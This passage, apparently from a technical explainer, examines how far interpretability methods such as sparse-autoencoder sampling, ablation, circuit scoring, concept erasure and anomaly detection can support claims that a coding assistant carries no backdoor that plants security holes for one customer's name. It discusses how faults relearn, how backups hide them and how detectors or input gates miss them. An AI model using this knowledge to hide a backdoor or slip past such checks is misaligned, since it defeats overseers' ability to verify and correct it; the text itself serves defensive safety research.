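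Longer training doesn't eliminate units that almost never recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of these units levelled off at about 8%. An older type of sparse autoencoder reduced the share to under 1%, but explained less of the variance.

How much this matters depends on what the unstable units are. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable units, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, so they reveal little about a backdoor.

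Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, although the individual directions differ. They propose that several features may lie close to a common plane, so that a sparse autoencoder can describe them equally well with many different sets of directions. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in one plane, and the learned units for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If so, a second run may be describing the same part of the network with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this doesn't explain every unstable unit.

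### Estimating how many features both runs missed

The overlap between two runs can in principle be used to estimate how many features neither of them found. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If three-quarters of the second catch carry marks, the first catch probably included about three-quarters of all the fish in the lake. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ features in the two runs and $m$ found in both, the estimated total is

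$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the GPT-2 dictionaries, an overlap of 75% implies about 21,800 features in total. Two runs together contain about 20,500 distinct features, so about 1,400 are missing from both. For Llama 3 8B, an overlap of 30% implies about 437,000 features in total, almost half of which are missing from both runs.

These numbers are unreliable because the method assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found. Most GPT-2 features turn up in either almost every run or almost none. If each had a 75% chance of turning up in each run, nearly all of them would reappear in 63 to 80 of the other 95 dictionaries. For every feature a run finds that had a 5% chance of appearing, it misses about 19 others like it. By this reasoning, the 10% of units that rarely recur represent at least 32,000 features, more than the simple formula gives for the whole network.

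That figure could be far too high. If the unstable units are only different descriptions of the same region, many of the supposedly missing features don't exist. The figure could also be too low, since runs that share a method and training data are not independent. A feature that no sparse autoencoder can represent, or one that never fires on the training text, will be missing from every run, so the overlap between runs can't reveal it. The company therefore can't use capture-recapture to put an upper limit on the number of features its dictionaries have missed.

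A developer can train several dictionaries, pool their units, remove near-duplicates and sample from the pool. The limit on how many features are unsafe then covers whatever any of the runs found. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the pooled units most likely to recur, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But keeping only these stable units would be risky for a safety claim. In Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook found five features that passed the odd-one-out test and corresponded to known functional sites in proteins, such as places where zinc binds, but four of the five fell below their stability cutoff. Rare, specific features like these are the closest analogue in these studies to a backdoor that responds to one customer's name.

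### A low share can still mean a high risk

One dangerous unit among 12 million may matter more than all the others together. A random sample of 3,000 live units has a 0.025% chance of including it. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that its dictionary contained a single backdoor unit, a clean sample would lower that to 9.998%. The limit of 0.1% is correct, but it does almost nothing to rule out such a unit.

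Sampling is more useful when the harm grows with the number of units involved. Suppose a tendency to write careless code is spread over 1% of the live units, about 120,000 of them. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30, enough for the company to estimate how common such units are. If it retrained the model, trained a new dictionary in the same way and found none in a fresh sample of the same size, that would be strong evidence of a large reduction, provided the labeller could still recognise any that remained.

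## Removing a component to test a claim, and why backups mislead

The coding-assistant company learns little about any single mechanism from sampling, but it can test one directly by ablating it and running the model again. Suppose it ablates the feature that fires on the customer's name. If security holes still appear at the same rate, the company may want to claim that they don't depend on that feature. If the holes stop appearing, it may want to release the altered model and claim that the fault is gone.

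Both conclusions depend on the rest of the network working as before, but later components take the ablated one's output as part of their input, so they change too, and their changes can hide the loss. A clear effect, larger than random ablations produce, is still good evidence that the behaviour depends on the component. "No effect" is an absence claim, and it is only as reliable as the search for anything that might have compensated for the missing component.

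### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes sentences that first mention Mary and John and then break off after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to the current position. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

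Researchers measure success by the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. These scores are logits, so each extra point of margin multiplies the ratio of the right name's probability to the other's by about 2.7. The average margin was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Removing the three heads that write the name does surprisingly little damage. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight "backup name movers", which the 2022 study had already identified, compensated for much of the loss, as their contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

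Single ablations can fail badly in extreme cases. Suppose component $a$ normally adds 2 to a score, and component $b$ makes up any shortfall from 2. Removing either one leaves the score at 2 because the other supplies it, and only removing both brings the score to zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup like $b$ can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers measure components one at a time in the intact model.

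### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of other components to make up for an ablated one. To measure it for an attention head, researchers compare the drop in the answer's score after ablation with the head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to that score. They can calculate the direct effect because a transformer's final activations are the sum of its components' outputs.

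$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{observed drop}$$

If a head adds 2.0 to the answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.4. Anyone who saw only the 0.6 drop would estimate the head's contribution at less than a third of its actual size.

McGrath and colleagues described this compensation in 2023 after removing whole layers, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the earlier work used a single dataset and that removing a whole layer is a drastic change. They ablated single heads in several model families, using general text. On average, the models compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, though rarely in full. The amount of compensation varied widely from one token to the next, and for some heads the direct effect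 hardly predicted the drop. On some tokens the model did better without the head. The company therefore can't correct an observed drop by multiplying it by a standard factor.

Some of the repair involves no other component. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final activations by a number $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too, which amplifies everything that remains. If no later component responds, the score changes by

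$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the invented example, suppose the answer's score was 20 and the divisor shrank enough to make $S/S'$ equal 1.02. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 20 - 1.02 \times 2.0$, or $-1.64$, so this step alone repairs 0.36 of the 2.0. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the step may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured.

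Another part of the compensation comes from components that normally work against the answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident. When the heads supporting an answer are removed, heads like these subtract less from its score because there is less support to counteract. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave similarly, with different neurons responding on different prompts.

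### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair on the name-completion task in six Pythia models, which have the same training data and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed heads until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 points of margin. The smallest model repaired the whole loss and ended slightly above its original margin. In the largest, about 0.38 points of the loss reached the output.

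One reason is that the smallest model relies more on suppression. When nothing is ablated, the heads that suppress the answer lower its margin by about 1.1 points in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so ablation can reduce suppression by more in the smallest model.

In another experiment, the researchers removed about 0.8 points and then froze the responding heads, holding their outputs at the values from the intact run so that they couldn't compensate.

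| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

If the trend holds for other tasks, a plain ablation will mislead researchers less in a large model than in a small one. But Gupta and colleagues tested only one kind of templated sentence. The backups also still had an effect in the largest model, where freezing them raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88, and they were harder to find. One head supplied 90% of the attention heads' positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model. A company that checked for backups by removing one or two extra heads could find the main one in the smaller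 model but miss most of those in the larger model.

### Do backups switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a part that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is usually wrong, and that self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along. They studied four open models judging whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers turned this signal down by degrees, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite statement, and measured how 81 later units responded. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal (1 when normal, 0 at the midpoint, $-1$ when reversed), the contribution of unit $r$ to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

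$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that these 52 units contributed more to the correct verdict as the main signal weakened. If a part switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

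If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a small nudge to the main signal would reveal the compensating parts before anyone removes anything. The model's weights may also help identify them, since units whose input weights align well with the main neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.73). A truly dormant backup, like the one in Gong and colleagues' proof, would not show up this way, but the GPT-2 backups they studied were not dormant, as they already contributed 0.57. Ahmad and colleagues tested one simple task at a single answer position, so a dangerous circuit might have backups of either kind. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Their intervention replaces a signal instead of deleting it, so it need not shrink the activations.

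The direct effect can also overstate a component's role. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of open models, layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The cancellation grows and shrinks with the earlier layer's output. Suppose the next layer always cancels 0.4 of the 2.0 that the invented head writes. Then 0.4 of the apparent repair of 1.4 is a contribution that never reached the output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern, which is a reason not to treat GPT-2 small as typical.

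### What to put in the component's place

The result of an ablation depends on what value replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which may do more than remove the component's contribution, because later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero can be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about the verdict. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it four times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, so the test does much more than remove the signal. On the false statement, zero pushes the neuron further toward "false", which strengthens the correct answer.

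Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so it removes only the information that varies within that set. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name to give but kept the information that a name belonged there. The company could easily choose the wrong reference prompts. If it averaged the customer-name feature over prompts that all mention the customer, the average would still indicate that customer, and the ablation would remove almost nothing.

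Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The values are realistic, but each result depends on the prompt that supplied them, so researchers need many runs. Resampling also disturbs normalisation less often than the alternatives. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

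### Looking for what compensated

The obvious remedy is to ablate components together, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 3.8 trillion sets of eight. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranking heads by how much their effect grows, which takes 284 evaluations. With this method, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

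The method has to start from the right main heads. When it started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its ranking was worse than chance. The method also performs much worse outside the GPT-2 circuit's documented backups. The ranking agreed with a separate measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

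Removing more heads also does more general damage, so a behaviour may disappear because the model has become worse overall. Researchers need to compare the result with removing the same number of random heads, and check performance on unrelated text.

Freezing suspected backup heads at their intact outputs tests whether they do the repairing. With the three main heads removed, freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by another 0.57 points. Freezing the top eight heads in Gong and colleagues' ranking instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide error range. The method needs an intact run of every prompt to supply the frozen values, and it puts the network into a state it would never reach on its own. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, freezing both kinds of head raised the damage to 1.77, twice the contribution removed.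 A figure obtained by freezing is therefore not necessarily the component's true importance.

Researchers can avoid the problem of repair by reporting direct effects, which they can calculate from a single run without removing anything. But a direct effect leaves out everything a component does through other components. In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect the repeated "John" affect the answer by influencing other heads, not by writing "Mary". Cho and colleagues found a similar division by depth among dictionary features that fire on a single word. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting such a feature in a late layer lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting one in an early layer. Across the Gemma models compared, early deletions disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late ones. A feature that detects a customer's name probably acts early and indirectly, so its direct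 effect on the code could be close to zero even if every security hole depended on it.

### When removed behaviour comes back

Suppose that ablating the circuit does stop the security holes in every test. The fault may still be present in a form that the tests don't trigger. A different spelling of the customer's name might activate another route, or a backup might respond only in long conversations. Later training can also restore what the ablation disabled, so a company that updates its assistant every month takes that risk with each update.

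In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the neurons most associated with a concept and then retrained the models. Performance recovered quickly, as neurons that already represented similar ideas came to represent the removed concept and part of its representation moved to earlier layers.

Recovery alone doesn't prove that anything survived the removal, because retraining could have taught the model the concept from scratch. Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell these cases apart in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models trained to lose certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. When the facts had been learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second group. Since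 the retraining had not supplied those answers, the information must still have been in the weights. The same test applies to ablation, but the 88% figure doesn't carry over directly because the unlearning methods changed the weights through training.

### Erasing a concept with a proof

Ablating specific components cannot rule out that another component carries the same information. Concept erasure instead alters the activations so that no probe in a given class can extract a chosen concept, whichever components produced the information. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, an erasure method proven to work against linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations.

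The proof is short for a concept that is either present or absent. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation when the company's customer is named and $\mu_0$ the average when another customer is. A linear reader gives activation $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, so its average scores on the two groups are $w\cdot\mu_1 + b$ and $w\cdot\mu_0 + b$. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that makes the two averages equal:

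$$\mu_1 = \mu_0 \;\Rightarrow\; w\cdot\mu_1 + b = w\cdot\mu_0 + b = c$$

The usual training losses for probes are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. A probe that always outputs $c$ therefore does at least as well as the original probe, whatever $w$ and $b$ are, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors evaluated with a convex loss. Suppose that after erasure one activation value is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often when it is present. Both averages are zero, but the squared value is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present, and the later layers of a network can compute nonlinear functions like this. Even a linear score with a cutoff can beat chance, because accuracy is not a convex loss. If one group has the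 value $1$ nine times in ten and $-9$ otherwise, and the other has $-1$ nine times in ten and $9$ otherwise, both averages are zero but a cutoff at zero is right 90% of the time.

The proof also applies only to the activations the researchers edited and to inputs like those they used to calculate the averages. If they erase the customer's name at one layer, a later attention head can copy it again from an earlier word they didn't edit. They can erase it at every layer and position, but each edit also removes whatever is correlated with the name. If this customer is the only one that uses a certain programming library, the assistant may get worse at writing code that uses it. The company also can't erase a trigger it doesn't know about.

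### What the company can claim

Suppose the assistant inserted a security hole on 120 of 300 randomly drawn prompts naming the customer. After the company ablated a set of heads, the assistant inserted none on 300 newly drawn prompts of the same kind. By the rule of three, the altered model's rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. The company can claim this regardless of what the backups are doing, because the claim is only about the tested model's outputs. To claim that the ablation removed a particular fault rather than damaging the model generally, the company also has to show that the altered model still passes ordinary coding tests and that the model still inserts the holes when random sets of heads are ablated instead.

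Finding no effect supports a weaker claim. If the rate were 40% both before and after the ablation, with 300 independent prompts each time, chance could still hide a change of about eight percentage points. The company can say that the model doesn't need those heads to insert the holes at roughly the same rate. To say that the heads play no part in inserting them in the intact model, it would have to look for backups by joint ablation, freeze any it found, and trace the heads' indirect effects as well as their direct ones. Even then, its claim would cover only the routes it had checked.

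Before claiming that the fault is gone for good, the company should put the altered model through the kind of training it plans for future updates, then test it again. It could also deliberately train the fault into a copy of the altered model and into a comparable model that never had it. If the altered model relearns the fault from 50 examples while the other takes 2,000 to train, the ablation probably disabled the mechanism but left most of it in the weights.

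## When a complete explanation covers only some inputs

The company's ablation results and explanations hold only for the kind of prompt it tested. Suppose it has traced the circuit the assistant uses to write login code when a request follows one of 15 standard forms, and that circuit accounts for nearly everything the assistant does with those forms. If a developer then pastes in half a file and types "fix this", the assistant may handle the request with components the company has never looked at.

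To detect this, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring the share of prompts on which the identified components have at least some minimum effect. That share might be 95% on the standard forms and 10% on pasted files, a difference that an average over mostly standard forms would hide.

### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes names and scored the circuit they found on three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin for the right name when researchers ablate every head outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the whole model $M$.

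A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the whole model does, meaning that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing duplicate. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Researchers who find only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when researchers remove the same heads $K$ from both:

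$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If $K$ is the one circuit the researchers know about, their explanation has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through the duplicate.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no dead weight. For each head $v$ there must be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)| \ \text{is large for some } K$$

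Every head in the name-completion circuit passed this test in a weak sense, changing the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

Completeness was harder to meet. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the mismatch. The random sets and the classes produced small mismatches, but the greedy search found one of 3.09 points, nearly as large as the margin. They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 points of the model, closer than the fuller circuit, so a company judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it, even though removing classes of heads showed that it was missing a great deal.

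All of these scores are averages over sentences from 15 templates. The circuit detects which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name ("Mary had a good day"). The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The explanation helped them predict a failure outside the templates, though they acknowledge that they don't fully understand the failure. Some heads attended to the second "Mary", which none of the original sentences contained.

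### Scores that change with the test

Even on its own templates, a circuit's score depends on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in an ablation test, including whether to cut single connections or whole heads and what to replace them with. It compares seven earlier studies and finds no two that made the same choices.

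The published 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with average values. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so cutting connections is arguably the fairer test. That test gave a median well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's margin is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 500%, gives nearly 290%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

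Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think this variation is largely harmless. The extreme scores tend to occur where the model's response is small, so they come from dividing by a small number and needn't indicate a bad circuit. The invented example has this problem, which the company could avoid by also reporting how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

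A more basic difficulty is that the choice of ablation partly defines the task being explained. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network whose mechanism was known because engineers had compiled it from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, so by that test it isn't part of the circuit. Setting them to zero removes the position information, so the connection then counts as part of the circuit. Both results are correct, because the first ablation tests whether the connection carries information that varies between inputs, while the second tests whether the network needs any information it carries. Likewise, the averages Wang and colleagues used for ablation preserved the information that a name should come next, so their circuit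 doesn't explain how GPT-2 small determines this.

### Searching for the worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. They avoided percentages and used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. For each circuit they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, giving a million pairs.

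| Circuit | Average divergence from the model | Worst found |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year later than a given one | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The name-completion circuit did worst when the object being given was a kiss or a necklace. These were two of only eight objects in the dataset, so the sentences weren't unusual. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active only for romantic objects. The year circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

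This test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations could come from a sentence about a different object and place. This mixing may have caused some of the divergence. But a safety claim about "sentences of this form" has to cover sentences about kisses and necklaces, and the average score did not reveal the problem with them.

If a company tests 1,049 random inputs from its domain, it can be 95% confident that the sixth-largest divergence is an upper limit for at least 99% of the domain. The test sets no limit for the rest of the domain.

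### Simplified models outside their domain

Researchers often simplify a component to understand it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the second layer attends to.

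A simplified version of the model using only four dimensions reproduced almost all the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where the simplified version was slightly more accurate. The second mismatch is worse for safety because someone relying on the simplified model would expect fewer mistakes than the original makes.

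The team found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. When the next word had already appeared in the function, simplifying one attention head left 75% of the model's correct predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so inputs outside the domain do not always produce one.

These failures probably occur because a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. In a small network described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping the two directions with the most variance preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance until researchers kept at least four directions. If familiar inputs depend mostly on easy features and unfamiliar ones on hard features, a simplification can look excellent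 on the familiar inputs and fail on the others.

### One task, several circuits

A model may also use different circuits for what people regard as a single task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found the important connections for each one. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in tasks that involved completing names or years, and training models to use fewer connections didn't clearly fix the problem. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

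The circuit that a search finds can change even when the type of prompt doesn't. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same data. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, so two equally large circuits would share about 72% of their connections. Changing the search settings sometimes left almost no overlap (0.071 in one case). Some of this instability comes from the approximate search methods, so it doesn't prove that the model has many circuits.

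Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several circuits into one. This may explain the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues' result.

Some circuits do carry over to new inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested another subject–verb circuit by changing only its activations and measuring how far the model's preference moved towards the opposite verb form. It moved 82% of the way with held-out subjects and 85% with held-out verbs. The circuit also kept working after every change to the sentence template except one, adding an adverb after the distracting noun. The results with held-out words gave no sign of this exception, so the company should test its circuit on new sentence templates even if it works well with new words.

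### When researchers can check every input

These doubts about unseen inputs don't apply to a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. Researchers can also prove limits on the errors of networks this small.

Yet an explanation that predicts all 12,769 answers may still describe the wrong calculation. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/113$. A network could add the two angles directly. It could also take the midpoint between the two points, which in complex numbers is

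$$\tfrac12\left(e^{i\theta_a}+e^{i\theta_b}\right)=\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)e^{i(\theta_a+\theta_b)/2}$$

The midpoint lies on a line at half the total angle, so doubling that angle gives the sum. When the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. A network that uses several such circles can still get every answer right, but its confidence depends on how far apart the numbers are. Researchers would have to look at its scores or its internals to know which method it uses. Friedman and colleagues report that by 2023 two other teams had found small networks that solve modular addition with qualitatively different algorithms, contrary to earlier findings.

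Barez and colleagues describe repeated revisions to explanations of networks trained on group operations. These revisions happened under the same favourable conditions. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form only 14,400 pairs. The 2023 explanation was that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The next team instead described how the networks sort rearrangements into blocks, although nobody had been wrong about what the networks output.

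The dispute matters if a company wants to edit such a network, or to assume that a second network trained on the same task works the same way, but not if the company only uses the network on inputs it has already checked.

### From a narrow claim to real use

A coding assistant will always receive inputs from outside the domain its developers have studied. Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate inside the domain and $q$ the share of real inputs that fall outside it. If the company knows nothing about the assistant's behaviour on outside inputs, it has to allow for failure on all of them. It can install a gate, a check that blocks outside inputs or sends them to a person. If the gate stops a share $g$ of them, then

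$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-q)\,\varepsilon + q\,(1-g)$$

Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs inside the domain, and 1% of real inputs fall outside it. Without a gate, the company can guarantee only that the overall failure rate is at most about 1%, which is a thousand times the rate inside the domain. Eliminating every failure inside the domain would barely lower that limit.

| Outside inputs that the gate stops | Limit on failures, as a share of all inputs |
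|---|---|
| None | 1.001% |
| 90% | 0.101% |
| 99% | 0.011% |
| 99.9% | 0.002% |

Even with a 99% gate, about nine-tenths of the remaining limit comes from inputs outside the domain. The company would usually gain more by improving the gate, or by extending the domain to more of what users send, than by studying the same domain more closely.

The true failure rate may be far lower, since models often do well on inputs that nobody has analysed. The company can use ordinary tests on inputs the explanation doesn't cover to lower its estimate, but it should then say that this part of the claim is based on those tests and not on the explanation.

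### What the company must prove about its gate

The argument now depends mostly on the gate, so the gate needs its own evidence. The strongest kind of gate enforces an exact rule, such as accepting only the 15 standard forms with every field chosen from a fixed list. If its code is correct, this gate blocks every other input. But it turns the assistant into a form-filling tool, which few customers would want.

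A gate based on whether a request looks familiar needs testing. As with planted faults, claiming a 99% success rate takes about 300 trials without a miss, and claiming 99.9% takes about 3,000. The trials must use a random sample of the outside inputs users send, because a test set the company writes itself contains only the kinds it has thought of. If one in ten real outside inputs belongs to a kind the gate always misses, a gate that stops 99% of the others stops only 89% overall. The limit on failures then rises from 0.011% to 0.11%.

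The company also has to measure $q$ by randomly sampling real requests and having people decide which are outside the domain. That share can change within weeks if a new type of customer signs up. An attacker can send only outside inputs, and a gate that stops 99% of them has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts.

Blocking too much also causes problems. If the gate stops 2% of ordinary requests, then out of every million requests it blocks 19,800 ordinary ones along with 9,900 outside inputs. Staff who review the blocked requests will find that two in three were fine, and they may start approving them without much thought.

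### Flagging unfamiliar internal reasons

A gate that reads only the input would pass an ordinary login request that contains a backdoor's trigger. In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection to deal with such cases. Researchers collect inputs on which they are confident that the model behaves well, and characterise how it produces its outputs there. They then flag any later output that the model seems to produce for different reasons. They only need to recognise that the reasons are new, not understand them, which makes the method attractive when coverage is low.

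A simple version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Its models give correct answers when a prompt names Alice and make systematic mistakes when it names Bob. The researchers joined the outputs of probes at every layer into one list of numbers, $x$, for each example. They fitted a bell-curve distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to easy questions naming Alice, and scored new examples by their distance from it:

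$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The detector then had to separate hard questions naming Bob from hard questions naming Alice. Using hard questions in both groups makes sense, because a detector that flagged everything difficult would be useless.

Later results are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal and anomalous examples well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably needs further advances before it is used in high-stakes ones.

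*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how far the trusted examples can account for an output, and treats a failure to do so as the warning sign. On a benchmark of backdoors in image models, the method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It clearly beat earlier methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models trained to hide the anomaly from detectors. The benchmark score combines how much a defence reduces successful attacks with how much it lowers ordinary accuracy, so 0.93 doesn't mean that the method catches 93% of backdoored inputs, and the company couldn't use it as $g$ in the formula above.

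The approach also depends heavily on the trusted set. If the assistant already inserts security holes on some trusted prompts and nobody has noticed, the detector will treat that mechanism as normal. If the set is too narrow, the detector will flag harmless requests in a programming language the set doesn't include.

### Stating the domain and noticing when inputs leave it

Barez and colleagues recommend beginning any evaluation by specifying the model, the layers and the behaviour, along with a test suite that has clear criteria for success. For a claim that depends on a circuit, the company could go further:

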